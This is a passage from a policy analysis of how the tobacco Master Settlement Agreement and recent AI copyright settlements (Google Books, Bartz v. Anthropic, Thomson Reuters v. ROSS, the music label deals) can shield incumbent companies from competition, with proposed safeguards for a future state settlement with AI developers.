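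On April 7, 37 attorneys general asked Byron to reduce the bond. They didn't ask him to change the verdict, and they said in their brief that they were protecting "innocent third parties", meaning the states and their citizens, rather than Philip Morris. Washington's attorney general, Christine Gregoire, said she was not trying "to bail out big tobacco", according to her office. The states had a reasonable case, because a bankrupt Philip Morris might have paid neither them nor the smokers who had just won. Mike Renner, who ran Ohio's tobacco prevention foundation, told Governing that it was better to keep the company in business and bound by the settlement's marketing rules.

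A week later Byron accepted a $6 billion note and $800 million in cash, which Philip Morris could pay in quarterly installments. The company made its April payment on time. In July an appeals court ruled that Byron had to follow the state's normal bond rule, which reinstated the $12 billion bond, according to KFF Health News' *Illinois Judge Reinstates $12 Billion Bond for Philip Morris Appeal*. The Los Angeles Times' *Court Slashes $12-Billion Bond for Philip Morris* reports that the Illinois Supreme Court restored the smaller bond in September. The court overturned the verdict in 2005.

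The states' brief shows that states would go to court to protect a signatory's finances, though nobody can say whether it changed Byron's mind. Haile thinks selling the payments would have prevented this, and says that seven states which stayed out of the brief had already sold some of theirs. This evidence is weak because two of the seven, Connecticut and Illinois, aren't on his own list of states that had sold payments. Washington and Alaska are on the list, yet their attorneys general signed the brief.

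### Appeal rules for signatories only

Several states then changed their laws to prevent the same thing in their courts. New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 195*, which became law in November 2003, caps the appeal bond at $50 million "regardless of the value of the judgment". The cap applies only to companies that signed the MSA, their successors and their affiliates, and its stated purpose is to secure the state's settlement money. A court can require more if a company is hiding or wasting its assets. California capped signatories' bonds at $150 million or the size of the verdict, whichever is less. *Appeal Bond Reform*, a list kept by ATRA, a group that campaigns to limit lawsuits, includes signatory-only caps of $100 million in Pennsylvania and $150 million in Oregon.

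These laws are the clearest case of states giving the signatories a legal advantage because of the payments. If a New Jersey court ordered a signatory to pay $500 million, the company could appeal by posting a $50 million bond. A firm that hadn't signed would have to post at least $500 million to appeal the same judgment, and might go bankrupt before a higher court could hear its case.

The effect on the cigarette market was probably small, since few small cigarette makers will face a judgment of that size, and any that worried about one could sign the MSA. The caps hurt plaintiffs, who had less security during appeals. A similar law for AI could do more damage. A verdict in a single case over a user's death might require an appeal bond that OpenAI could easily post but a small chatbot company could not. If a legislature thinks large appeal bonds are unfair, it should cap them for every defendant.

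### How the states spent the money

When the states settled, several officials said the money should go to health. Gregoire said that spending it on anything else would violate "the integrity of the historic agreement". But the MSA doesn't restrict how states use the payments, and GAO found in its survey for fiscal years 2000 to 2005 that most of the money went to other purposes.

| Use | Amount (billions of dollars) | Share (percent) |
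|---|---|---|
| Health care | 16.8 | 30.0 |
| Budget shortfalls | 12.8 | 22.9 |
| Not yet allocated | 6.6 | 11.9 |
| General purposes | 4.0 | 7.1 |
| Infrastructure | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Education | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| Repaying bonds | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Tobacco growers and their regions | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Tobacco control | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Other | 2.4 | 4.3 |

States gave slightly more of their tobacco settlement money to tobacco growers and their regions than to tobacco control. The share for tobacco control later fell below 3 percent, according to St. Claire, Kintopf and colleagues (2019), in *What States Preparing for Opioid Lawsuit Funds Can Learn from Tobacco*.

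This was a serious failure of health policy, but it matters much less for competition. Haile argues that states should reserve the money for treating and preventing smoking, because their need for it would then fall as smoking declines. That works when smokers quit, but if they switch to an outside firm's brand, the state has just as many smokers to treat and less money to treat them with, so it still has a reason to protect the signatories.

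Reserving the money for good causes can even make a signatory easier to defend, because a plea to protect those causes is more persuasive than a plea to protect the general fund. In their brief, the attorneys general relied heavily on the harm that a missed payment would do to health programs. New Jersey's law begins with a list of services that includes tobacco prevention, elder care and cancer research.

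### Why states kept raising cigarette taxes

The payments gave states a financial interest in the companies, but states still adopted measures that reduced smoking. Nearly all of them raised cigarette taxes, and many restricted indoor smoking. They were less willing to spend money on prevention. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New National Report Finds States* (2003) says that 21 states and the District of Columbia raised cigarette taxes in 2002, and that states then cut spending on tobacco prevention by 11 percent.

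How the MSA divides its payments helps explain the tax increases. Each state gets a fixed percentage of a national total, so it bears only a small part of the loss when its residents smoke less. Suppose a state gets 2 percent of the payments and its residents buy 100 million packs a year at $4, including 50 cents of state tax (invented figures). If the state adds another $1 of tax and smokers respond as economists estimated, sales fall by 10 percent. The state then collects $90 million in new tax and loses $5 million of the old. At 33 cents a pack, the national settlement payments fall by about $3.3 million, of which the state loses about $66,000.

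The threat to Philip Morris's solvency was different because it put every state's payment at risk at once. The same states could therefore raise cigarette taxes at home and unite to protect the company in Illinois.

Citizens Against Government Waste's *Up In Smoke* quotes a study that found weaker tobacco control in states with higher settlement payments. The money may have influenced policy, but states that receive more also differ in other ways, and those differences could explain the correlation instead.

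Tax increases are a poor test of whether states favor the signatories over newcomers, because a cigarette tax applies to every brand. A state can raise it without helping outside firms take customers from Philip Morris. A better test is whether states that depended on the payments gave up rules that favored the signatories. They mostly tightened the escrow statutes instead, and some added the appeal-bond caps.

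### Safeguards for an AI settlement

The most important safeguard is a fixed sum that doesn't depend on the signatory's users, revenue or market share. If OpenAI owed the states $1 a year for each user and a newcomer attracted 20 million of those users, the states would lose $20 million a year, but they would lose nothing if the sum were fixed. The settlement should also rule out payment in shares, which a developer short of cash might offer, because shares would make the states part-owners of the company. The drawback of a fixed sum is that the states get no more money if the product spreads and does more harm than anyone expected. To get more, they would have to sue again over new conduct or ask the legislature for a tax that applies to every developer.

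Even when the sum is fixed, the states have a financial interest in the company surviving until it has paid. Meta's guaranteed payments carry little of this risk because Meta is very profitable, but many AI developers are not. A shorter payment schedule reduces the risk, but the states receive less money. Suppose a developer offers $100 million a year for ten years. It discounts future payments at 12 percent a year, the return its investors expect, while the states discount them at 6 percent. The table uses these invented figures to show what the states would receive under shorter schedules that cost the developer the same.

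| Schedule | Payments | Cost to the developer in today's money | Value to the states in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | $100 million a year | $565 million | $736 million |
| Three years | $235 million a year | $565 million | $629 million |
| At signing | $565 million | $565 million | $565 million |

Taking everything at signing costs the states $171 million in this example, and a three-year schedule costs $107 million. But the 6 percent rate is right only if the developer is certain to pay. If the states think it might fail within ten years, they should discount the later installments more heavily, and the shorter schedules then lose little or nothing by comparison. A state that insists on a longer schedule could ask for a bank guarantee, so that it doesn't need to rescue the developer to get paid.

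A ban on borrowing against the payments keeps investors from becoming another group that needs the signatory to stay solvent. It also keeps the arrangement easier to change. New Jersey, for example, has pledged to its tobacco bondholders that the settlement money will go directly to the corporation that issued the bonds until they are repaid, as Justia's *Pledge, agreement between State and corporation* (2023) records. The ban should cover counties and specially created corporations, since both have sold tobacco bonds. Under the ban, a state can't turn the payments into cash during a budget crisis, and it keeps the risk of default that Haile wanted to pass to investors. Both drawbacks are small with a three-year schedule.

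An independent trustee could hold the money and release it according to a plan set at the start, with a reserve for late payments so that a missed installment would not immediately leave a gap in a state's budget. The MSA contains something similar on a small scale. Hering notes that the companies had to pay $25 million a year for ten years to a separate foundation, now called the Truth Initiative, for work against youth smoking. But a trustee charges fees, and voters can't remove one that spends badly. It might also defend the signatory more single-mindedly than an attorney general would, because its only job would be to collect the payments. Its mandate should therefore forbid it to lobby legislatures or to take the signatory's side in other people's lawsuits.

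## Antitrust law and court approval

Antitrust law bans agreements that restrain competition, and a judge usually has to approve a settlement before it becomes a court order. Either check could have stopped the tobacco deals from protecting the companies that signed them, but neither did. Two federal appeals courts accepted that the Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) had created a cartel if the plaintiffs' allegations were true, but the agreement survived.

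### The warning of 1997

In August 1997 three members of Congress asked the Federal Trade Commission how the proposed national tobacco settlement would affect cigarette prices and profits. The agency's staff expected the companies to raise prices by at least the full cost of the settlement, as they had done with past taxes. After the federal cigarette tax rose by 8 cents in 1983, for example, the retail price went up by 16 cents.

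They also modeled larger increases, in case the deal helped the companies coordinate. The table combines their estimates into a total effect over 25 years, with future sums discounted to their value at the time. Profits are after income tax and exclude any value the companies gained from the limits on lawsuits.

| Price rise compared with added cost (percent) | Extra price beyond that cost (cents a pack) | Change in companies' profits | Change in government revenue |
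|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | −$10 billion | +$100 billion |
| 125 | 14 | +$6 billion | +$107 billion |
| 200 | 57 | +$46 billion | +$133 billion |

Even moderately better coordination would have turned the companies' loss into a gain. What happened later was closer to the bottom row, since prices before tax increases rose by more than twice the MSA's charge. The MSA was a different deal, and other factors also raised prices, but the staff were right to look beyond the charge.

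The staff objected most strongly to a clause that exempted the tobacco companies from antitrust law, allowing them to "jointly confer, coordinate or act in concert" to reduce smoking by minors. The Justice Department had to approve the companies' general plan, but not the specific actions they took under it. The staff pointed out that the companies could submit a vague plan to follow the law's purposes, then agree on prices without disclosing it.

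The staff also thought the exemption was mostly unnecessary, because each company would pass on the payments and obey the advertising limits without talking to the others. If the payments depended on market share, a neutral third party could collect the sales figures. If shops sold to children, the state could suspend their licenses. The staff saw a possible need for an exemption only if a court struck down the advertising limits on free-speech grounds. The companies might then want to keep to the limits by agreement, and Congress could permit that without permitting any discussion of prices. Congress had passed a similarly narrow exemption in 1990, which for three years let television companies agree on guidelines about violence but excluded boycotts.

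They also feared that the large companies would use the exemption to compensate a rival that held prices down, such as Liggett. Something like this happened even without an exemption. According to Bulow, Liggett threatened to stay out of the MSA and flood the market with cheap cigarettes. Philip Morris then agreed to pay it $300 million for three dying brands with sales of $40 million a year. Half was due as soon as Liggett signed the MSA, and Liggett could keep it even if the government blocked the sale.

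The MSA has no antitrust exemption, so the companies needed other defences when people sued them.

### Two defences against an antitrust claim

The Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, applies to business agreements. Courts have held that it does not prohibit two kinds of conduct involving government.

The Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after Supreme Court cases of 1961 and 1965, protects people from antitrust liability for petitioning the government. In the 1961 case, railroads had run a deceptive campaign for laws that would ruin their competitors in trucking. The Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply because the campaign was political activity. A company may lobby purely to destroy a rival, and it is not liable under antitrust law for the harm that the resulting law does. It loses this protection if its petition is a sham, such as a hopeless lawsuit filed only to burden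 a competitor with legal expenses.

State-action immunity protects restraints that a state itself imposes. A state may give an electricity company a monopoly and regulate its prices, but it can't simply allow private companies to fix theirs. When private companies make some of the decisions, courts apply a test from *Midcal*, a 1980 Supreme Court case about California wine. The state must have clearly expressed the restraint as its own policy, and state officials must actively supervise it. California failed the supervision requirement because its law held wine sellers to prices that producers chose, and no official checked whether those prices were reasonable.

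### The wholesalers' case

In the Third Circuit case *A.D. Bedell Wholesale Company, Inc. v. Philip Morris Incorporated* (2001), cigarette wholesalers who bought directly from the large tobacco companies said they had paid inflated prices. They calculated that a rise of 19 cents a pack would have covered the settlement payments, but the companies had raised prices by 45 cents immediately and by another 31 cents later.

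A trial judge had dismissed the case without hearing evidence, so the appeals court had to assume that the wholesalers' factual allegations were true. It held that they had properly described an output cartel, in which competitors restrict what they sell to keep prices high. The MSA set no prices or quotas, but a signatory that cut its price and won customers would owe a larger share of the payments, and the escrow statute held back newcomers.

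The court also rejected the state-action defence. The states had made their policy clear enough, but their supervision was inadequate. They could inspect company records and enforce the advertising limits, but no official could object if Philip Morris raised its prices. The judges noted that California had likewise regulated wine labels, advertisements and hours of sale, and that the Supreme Court in *Midcal* had not counted any of this as adequate supervision.

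The wholesalers still lost, because the court held that negotiating a settlement with a state is a form of petitioning. Noerr-Pennington therefore protected the companies from liability for the deal and for the laws that followed it.

One practical argument for this rule is that few companies would settle with a state if they then had to pay triple antitrust damages for doing so. But the ruling treats a contract that competitors carry out for decades as though it were only a request. In *A.D. Bedell Wholesale Co. v. Philip Morris*, a brief supporting the wholesalers, the Cato Institute argued that neither defence should cover a deal that exceeded the states' own powers. The American Antitrust Institute, in its first submission to the Supreme Court, asked it to review the decision, but the Court declined in 2002.

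### The importers' case

Two importers avoided the problem by challenging a New York law instead of the companies. They sold foreign cigarettes whose makers had neither signed the MSA nor paid into escrow, and the state's new certification rules would have shut those brands out. Judge Winter (2004), in *Freedom Holdings Inc. v. Spitzer*, held for the Second Circuit that Noerr-Pennington protects the people who ask for a law but not the law itself. He suggested that tobacco executives would have been in legal trouble long before if they had made the same arrangement without the states.

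New York had trouble explaining why it needed the restraint. Governor George Pataki had recommended the law as a way to prevent reductions in the state's settlement payments. Winter observed that a flat tax on every cigarette would raise money and discourage smoking without suppressing competition. He doubted that a state may protect a cartel just to share its profits. The court reinstated the antitrust claim, although a second judge, Robert Sack, thought New York might still show that the whole scheme was the state's own.

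The importers lost at trial, and the same appeals court upheld the result in *Freedom Holdings, Inc. v. Cuomo* (Raggi, 2010). They had claimed that escrow cost so much that it forced outside firms to join the MSA. The trial judge found otherwise. In 2007 outside firms deposited $5.02 a carton, while the original signatories paid $5.31 and later signatories paid $5.07 on sales above any exempted share. Executives of outside firms testified that they set their own prices, and those firms' market share had grown more than tenfold between 1997 and 2007. The appeals court concluded that the escrow statute worked much like the flat tax that Winter had preferred.

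This decision is weaker evidence about competition than its numbers make it appear. The outside firms had grown while the leaders charged high prices, and by 2007 their market share was well below its peak. The appeals judges also had to accept the trial judge's findings unless those findings were clearly wrong. The importers failed to prove that the statute forced them into a cartel, but that is a much narrower question than whether the settlement harmed competition.

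### The smoker's case

In California, a smoker, Steve Sanders, sued the four companies and the state's attorney general. He alleged that prices had risen by $12.20 a carton between late 1998 and early 2002, more than twice what the settlement required. Writing for the Ninth Circuit in *Sanders v. Brown*, Clifton (2007) accepted that the state's laws might raise prices and "dissuade some potential market entrants".

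The court still dismissed the case. Federal antitrust law overrides a state law only if the state law requires or authorizes conduct that is illegal in every case, or puts irresistible pressure on a company to break the law. Clifton criticized Winter's decision for ignoring this requirement. An outside firm could still charge less than the large companies and make a normal profit, even after paying into escrow. The court also held that the companies were immune for negotiating with a state, according to FindLaw's *Sanders v. Brown* (2007), a summary of the ruling. It disagreed with the Third Circuit about state action and treated the settlement and the statutes as the state's own acts. Appeals courts in four other circuits have also rejected antitrust challenges to escrow statutes.

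Together these rulings left hardly anyone able to challenge the MSA itself. Wholesalers can claim damages for inflated prices, but the companies' immunity blocks those claims. Smokers generally can't claim federal damages, because they buy from shops rather than from the manufacturers. Outside firms can't sue over the signatories keeping prices high, because high prices help them. Raggi therefore left open whether the signatories had illegally divided the market among themselves.

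### What a judge checks before approving a deal

A judge's review depends on who is settling. The rules for state cases vary, so the first row of the table describes the usual practice.

| Type of settlement | What the judge asks | Who gets notice | Can a competitor be heard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent judgment between a state and a company | Whether it is lawful, reasonable and free of collusion | Often nobody outside the case | Only if the judge agrees to let it join the case or file a brief |
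| Private class action in federal court | Whether it is "fair, reasonable, and adequate" for the class | Class members, and certain state and federal officials | It has no right to object unless it belongs to the class, but it can ask to file a brief |
| Antitrust case brought by the US Justice Department | Whether it is in the public interest, including its effect on competition | The public, with at least 60 days to comment | Yes, in writing, and the department must respond |

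The Tunney Act of 1974, in the last row, is the only one of these procedures that always requires an analysis of competition. It doesn't apply to suits by states, so it didn't cover the tobacco or Meta settlements and wouldn't cover the states' cases against OpenAI.

The MSA required each signatory and each state with a pending suit to submit the agreement to that state's court. New York's consent decree was in place by December 23, 1998, one month after the signing. The judge in the Meta case entered the judgment on the day of the settlement, which left competitors too little time to prepare a serious objection.

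Judges also tend to look for direct burdens on absent companies. The Supreme Court confirmed in 1986 that a consent judgment can't impose duties on a company that never agreed to it. This rule protects newcomers from direct burdens, but it makes indirect ones easier to miss. The 1998 judgments imposed no duties on outside firms, because the escrow statutes would do that. A judge could have foreseen this by reading the model statute, which the parties had attached to the agreement as an exhibit.

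Some judges do consider how a settlement would affect competition. In 2011 a federal judge rejected the Google Books settlement, partly because it would have given Google an advantage over its competitors.

### Whether Congress must consent

The Constitution's Compact Clause forbids states from making agreements with each other without the consent of Congress. Forty-six states joined the MSA only months after Congress had refused to enact a similar plan, so the objection that it violated the clause has obvious appeal. Bulow strengthens the objection by pointing out that smokers in a state that stayed out would still have paid the nationwide charge, even in North Carolina, where the legislature had passed a bill to stop the attorney general from suing the companies.

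The Supreme Court, however, reads the clause to require Congress's consent only when an agreement increases the states' power at the expense of the federal government. In 1978 the Court allowed a multistate tax commission to operate without consent, partly because each state could withdraw and could reject the commission's rules. The Fourth Circuit used this reasoning in 2002 to uphold the MSA, which gave the states more leverage over cigarette companies but took no power from the federal government. The Third Circuit had not decided the issue in the wholesalers' case because their complaint did not raise it. Other plaintiffs raised it in *Mariana v. Fisher*, and the trial court dismissed their case, as the Third Circuit recounted in 2003.

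An AI settlement would be more vulnerable to a Compact Clause challenge if it set up a permanent multistate body that could write new rules for developers, or if the states promised each other not to pass different laws. Drafters can avoid both problems by letting each state withdraw and keep its own enforcement powers. The clause is a useful limit on how a settlement is designed, but objectors probably couldn't use it to defeat a settlement.

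### Protecting competition in an AI settlement

If OpenAI settled with the states, it would probably get the same petitioning immunity as the cigarette companies. A settlement with private plaintiffs would be riskier, because most lower courts that have considered such settlements have denied them immunity, according to Competition Policy International's *Noerr-Pennington’s Furtherance Standard for Petitioning Immunity*. The article supports immunity for settlements with government, but the Supreme Court had not ruled on either kind when the article appeared. ChatGPT's subscribers pay OpenAI directly, so the rule that keeps smokers from claiming damages would not apply to them, but they would still have to overcome the immunity.

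The Third Circuit noted that antitrust immunity doesn't cover a restraint that results directly from private action, even if officials passively approve it. If a settlement let OpenAI and other signatories write the safety tests that every chatbot had to pass, a state official should review each test, have the power to reject it, and publish the reasons for the decision. Meta's matching clause instead leaves some decisions about rivals to Meta. A settlement should also say that it gives no antitrust exemption and permits no discussion of prices.

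Antitrust suits against these deals have a poor record, so the best time to object is before a judge approves one. The states could make that possible by publishing the draft with a competition impact statement like the one the Tunney Act requires. It would describe the market before the deal, estimate what each term would cost a small developer, and explain why a less restrictive term would not work. New York could not give that explanation when Winter asked for it. The statement should also list every payment between competitors that is connected with the deal. In 1998, such a list would have shown a judge Philip Morris's $300 million purchase from Liggett. The states' own economists should write the statement, because OpenAI would have an interest in its conclusions.

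Rivals need notice and enough time to respond, and the Tunney Act's 60 days is a reasonable minimum. The states should write directly to companies named in the draft settlement and to developers of open-weight models, and accept short comments from start-ups that can't afford a lawyer. Because the states have sued OpenAI in their own courts, a small company might have to file comments in a dozen places. To avoid this, the states could collect one set of comments and give it to every judge. Protections for children could take effect in the meantime, so that only the terms that affect competitors would have to wait. Judges should read the comments skeptically, because Google or Anthropic might oppose an exemption for small developers simply to avoid helping smaller competitors.

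Continuing jurisdiction is useful only if the firms that a settlement might harm can invoke it. Under the MSA, state courts keep the power to settle disputes between the states and the signatories, but outside firms have no comparable right to request changes. An AI judgment could let an outside developer go to court with evidence that a term had raised its costs or kept it out of the market. The judge could then suspend that term and leave OpenAI's other duties in force. To prevent nuisance claims, the judgment could require the developer to show a substantial burden before anyone else had to respond.

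Under the MSA, attorneys general also hold at least two meetings a year and a major conference every three years to evaluate the agreement and coordinate efforts against youth smoking. Each signatory may send three people, but the agreement doesn't reserve a place for outside firms or put competition on the agenda. In an AI settlement, an independent economist could report to the court every two years on prices, profits per user, new companies and small companies' compliance costs. The signatories should send their data to the economist and not to each other, as the Federal Trade Commission staff suggested for cigarette sales. Any term that raised competitors' costs would then lapse unless the states persuaded the judge that it still prevented harm.

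If the states offer none of this, an objector can ask the judge for permission to file a brief, and can ask the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department to submit its own views. Three members of Congress requested the 1997 report, and it reached Congress while legislators could still reject the deal.

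## Copyright settlements and the cost of training data

AI developers now need the right to copy millions of books, which was also at issue in the Google Books settlement that a judge rejected in 2011. Developers train their models on enormous collections of text, images and music, much of it under copyright, and some have already signed large settlements over how they got it. If those settlements make training data more expensive for later entrants, they could protect the companies that signed them, even if they don't mention competitors.

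### Rights that only Google would have had

Authors and publishers sued Google in 2005 for scanning whole collections at large research libraries without asking the copyright owners. By 2011 Google had scanned twelve million books, according to JD Supra's *Court Rejects Google Books Settlement*. The parties proposed a settlement in which Google would pay $125 million and could sell access to entire books.

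A class settlement binds every member of the class who doesn't opt out. Under the Google deal, the owner of an out-of-print book had to opt out to stop Google from displaying it, as Mallesons' *Google Books settlement rejected* explains. Some of these books were orphan works, still under copyright but with owners nobody could identify or find. Those owners would never opt out, so Google would have received a licence to their books without their knowledge.

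Amazon could not have bought the same licence, because nobody could sell it. It would have had to copy the books illegally, wait for a class action and hope to settle on similar terms. If, to use invented figures, 10 million books were out of print and 3 million of them were orphans, Google could sell all 10 million, while a rival could sell at most 7 million, however much it was willing to pay for licences.

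The US Justice Department, Amazon and Microsoft objected to the Google Books settlement. The judge agreed that it would give Google a "de facto monopoly over unclaimed works", as Law360's *Fate of Google Books Up in Air After Ruling* (2011) reported. The deal's defenders had a serious argument that without it, nobody could safely sell orphan works, so readers would have no seller rather than one.

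In *The Authors Guild et al v. Google Inc*, Judge Chin (2011) accepted that a universal digital library would benefit many people but concluded that the settlement "would simply go too far". The lawsuit was about scanning books and showing short extracts in search results. The settlement would also have licensed the future sale of whole books, which he thought a class action couldn't do. He objected to rewarding Google's copying without permission with an advantage over its competitors, and he thought Congress should deal with orphan works.

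Chin suggested that many of his concerns would ease if the settlement covered only owners who opted in, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2011). An opt-in settlement would have left out orphan works, so Google would have had no more right to them than Amazon did.

Google went back to court, where Judge Chin ruled in 2013 that scanning books for search was fair use, the exception in copyright law that allows some copying without permission. An appeals court agreed in 2015. Competitors could rely on those rulings, whereas the settlement would have licensed only Google. But the rulings didn't give anyone the right to sell whole books.

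### What Anthropic paid for

Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The company had bought and scanned printed books, but it had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies from collections such as LibGen and PiLiMi. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training its models on books and scanning books it had bought were fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. The authors could therefore take their claims over the pirated copies to trial, and the two sides agreed to settle that August.

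Copyright law lets a court award a sum within a fixed range for each work, so owners don't have to prove what they lost. *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) counts 482,460 works in the case. The table multiplies that number by several possible awards per work.

| Award | Per work | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | $200 | $96 million |
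| Usual minimum | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement, before fees and costs | about $3,100 | $1.5 billion |
| Highest possible | $150,000 | $72 billion |

A court was unlikely to award $72 billion, and judges have questioned whether awards that large would be constitutional. But the range of possible damages shows why Anthropic would pay four times the usual minimum to avoid a trial.

In return, Anthropic got a narrow release from claims over its copying of the listed books before August 25, 2025, including copying for training. Owners kept their claims over anything its models produce and anything it did from that date on. Anthropic must destroy the pirated copies, and it told the court that none of its commercially released language models had trained on those two collections. If so, the $1.5 billion bought no training data. It was a lump sum for past conduct, which adds nothing to a newcomer's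 costs.

By April 2026 claimants had come forward for 91.3 percent of the works, leaving about 42,000 unclaimed. Owners who stayed silent lost their past claims, as they would have under the Google deal. But Anthropic gained no right to use their books in future, so it has nothing like Google's monopoly over orphan works.

Some authors wanted the settlement to require licensing schemes, credit for sources in Anthropic's outputs, deletion of its models or a ban on training with scanned books. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, ruled that these demands went beyond the settlement and approved it on July 20, 2026. Several people have appealed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Anthropic is paying in four installments, the last due in September 2027, according to Silicon Canals.

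### A price for piracy or a price for entry

One criticism of the settlement is that it sets a price only rich companies can pay. Anthropic could afford it. When the company announced a $13 billion funding round in September 2025, it put its annualized revenue at more than $5 billion. The settlement came to less than 30 percent of a year's revenue at that rate and about 12 percent of the funding round.

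A hypothetical start-up that has raised $20 million could pay $3,000 each for about 6,700 books, or 1.4 percent of the works in the case. Even the usual minimum in statutory damages for the full list would be 18 times the money it had raised. If it had downloaded the same pirated books, a lawsuit would probably put it out of business, while Anthropic settled and continued operating.

But a start-up that buys its books owes nothing under the settlement. At an invented price of $15 each, one copy of every listed book would cost $7.2 million, or about half a percent of what Anthropic is paying. That is still more than a third of the start-up's money, before scanning costs, and a library of seven million books would cost $105 million. The cost of buying books is a barrier for a small developer, but it comes from the law against piracy, not from the settlement. A newcomer can reduce this cost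 by using books whose copyright has expired, or avoid most of it by adapting an open-weight model.

On this evidence, the settlement put a price on piracy but didn't change the cost of lawful training, which remains uncertain. Alsup's fair-use ruling doesn't bind any other court, and the settlement ended the case without setting a precedent for the rest of the industry, as The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* points out. Two days after Alsup ruled, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same district, found for Meta in a similar case but said that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal. Authors could therefore sue even a newcomer that had paid for every book, and a small company may not be able to afford the years of litigation needed to win.

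If courts ruled that training on books isn't fair use, Anthropic would have one advantage over newer developers. Its settlement releases it from claims over training on the listed books before August 2025, while a company that started in 2027 would need permission to use them. That advantage should fade quickly, because developers replace their models often and the release doesn't cover new training. A release that covered future training would have given Anthropic a much larger advantage over its competitors.

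### The ROSS ruling

The first federal appeals court to decide whether AI training was fair use ruled against a start-up, ROSS Intelligence. ROSS built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from judges' opinions, which were free to use. To train the system, a contractor wrote about 25,000 practice questions and answers, drawing on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to opinions in its Westlaw database. A trial judge found that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

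On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit upheld that decision. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS had used the headnotes for a purpose much like their original one, and had done so to build a product that would take customers from Westlaw.

ROSS couldn't have paid for a licence. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide* (2026), Thomson Reuters had refused it one while using the headnotes to train its own AI search tool. Newer companies in the business saw a threat to themselves and supported ROSS in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025). But ROSS could have paid lawyers to write its questions directly from the opinions, without copying Westlaw. That would have cost more,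 but Thomson Reuters had paid its own editors to write the headnotes.

Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. ROSS's system only retrieved existing text, and the court emphasized that the case did not involve generative AI. Before the decision, *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) noted that headnotes are less creative than the works in the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and that ROSS competed more directly with the company it copied. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues that the reasoning still threatens those companies. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (Authors Alliance, 2026) objects that the court protected the headnotes too readily, because there are a limited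 number of ways to state a point of law.

The ruling binds federal trial courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, and the largest AI copyright cases are in California and New York. It may still be more dangerous to small developers than to OpenAI. A general chatbot doesn't replace any one database, but start-ups often begin with a specialized product that competes with an established company that may own the best training data.

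The trial judge's reasoning could also make other companies' licences count against newcomers. Fair use depends partly on whether copying harms the market for the original. According to Sullivan and Seibel (2025), the judge held that harm to a potential market for AI training data was enough. On that reasoning, each licence a rich developer signs helps to show that such a market exists, which makes it harder for the next company to argue that it can train without a licence. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected the lost-licensing argument for books, partly because it is circular, since owners lose licence fees only if the law already entitles them to charge. If other courts accept the argument, settlements that include licences could raise the cost of entry even for companies that aren't party to them.

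### The music settlements

Record companies have gone further than authors by turning some of their lawsuits into continuing licences. In June 2024 the three largest, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Udio and Suno, two companies whose AI generates songs from written descriptions. The table lists the main deals that followed in the autumn of 2025.

| Date | Record company | AI company | Type of deal |
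|---|---|---|---|
| October 29 | Universal | Udio | Settlement and licence |
| October 30 | Universal | Stability AI | Partnership |
| November 19 | Warner | Stability AI | Partnership |
| November 19 | Warner | Udio | Settlement and licence |
| November | Universal, Sony and Warner | Klay Vision | Licence |
| November | Warner | Suno | Settlement and licence |

The contracts are not public, but the record companies clearly haven't given any one developer exclusive use of their music. Universal announced its deals with Udio and Stability AI within 24 hours of each other, according to Manatt's *What UMG’s AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists*. The best evidence that a new company can enter the market is Klay's licences, which ETCentric's *WMG Resolves Litigation with Udio in a Big Week for AI Music* mentions. Klay was a start-up when it licensed music from all three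 major record companies, in the same month that Warner settled with Udio.

The conditions are strict, however. Udio agreed to keep its users' songs inside a "walled garden" and to add filters and fingerprinting, which identifies recordings automatically, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music settles Udio lawsuit, strikes deal for licensed AI music platform*. Users of its new subscription service can't download what they make, Newsday reported. Filtering is partly a fixed cost, whereas the ban on downloads affects competition by keeping AI songs off the streaming services where they would compete with the record companies' own music. The ban therefore protects Universal more than it protects Udio.

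Suno is a test of whether an AI music company needs every large catalogue. In September 2026 it replaced all its models with v6, which it had retrained from scratch. ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026) reports that Suno trained v6 on data about users' preferences and music from Warner, BMG and Believe, and that its chief executive said the models contain nothing from Universal or Sony. The partners receive an undisclosed share of Suno's revenue. If the models are good enough to keep Suno's customers, a newcomer could also do without two of the three largest record companies.

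Universal and Sony dispute Suno's account in a new lawsuit. Campbell's *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (2026) reports their argument that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music. The complaint lists 60,202 recordings, up from 560 in the 2024 case, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). Damages would be about $45 million at the usual minimum of $750 per recording and about $9 billion at the maximum. The labels also accuse Suno of bypassing YouTube's technical protection to copy songs. A court could find against Suno on that claim even if it decided that training on music was fair use, much as Alsup separated training from piracy.

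Another music company, Reservoir, sued Suno and Anthropic in October 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir over songs by Joni Mitchell* (2026). A licence from one record company protects an AI developer only from that company, so a newcomer may have to negotiate with many copyright owners before it can launch safely.

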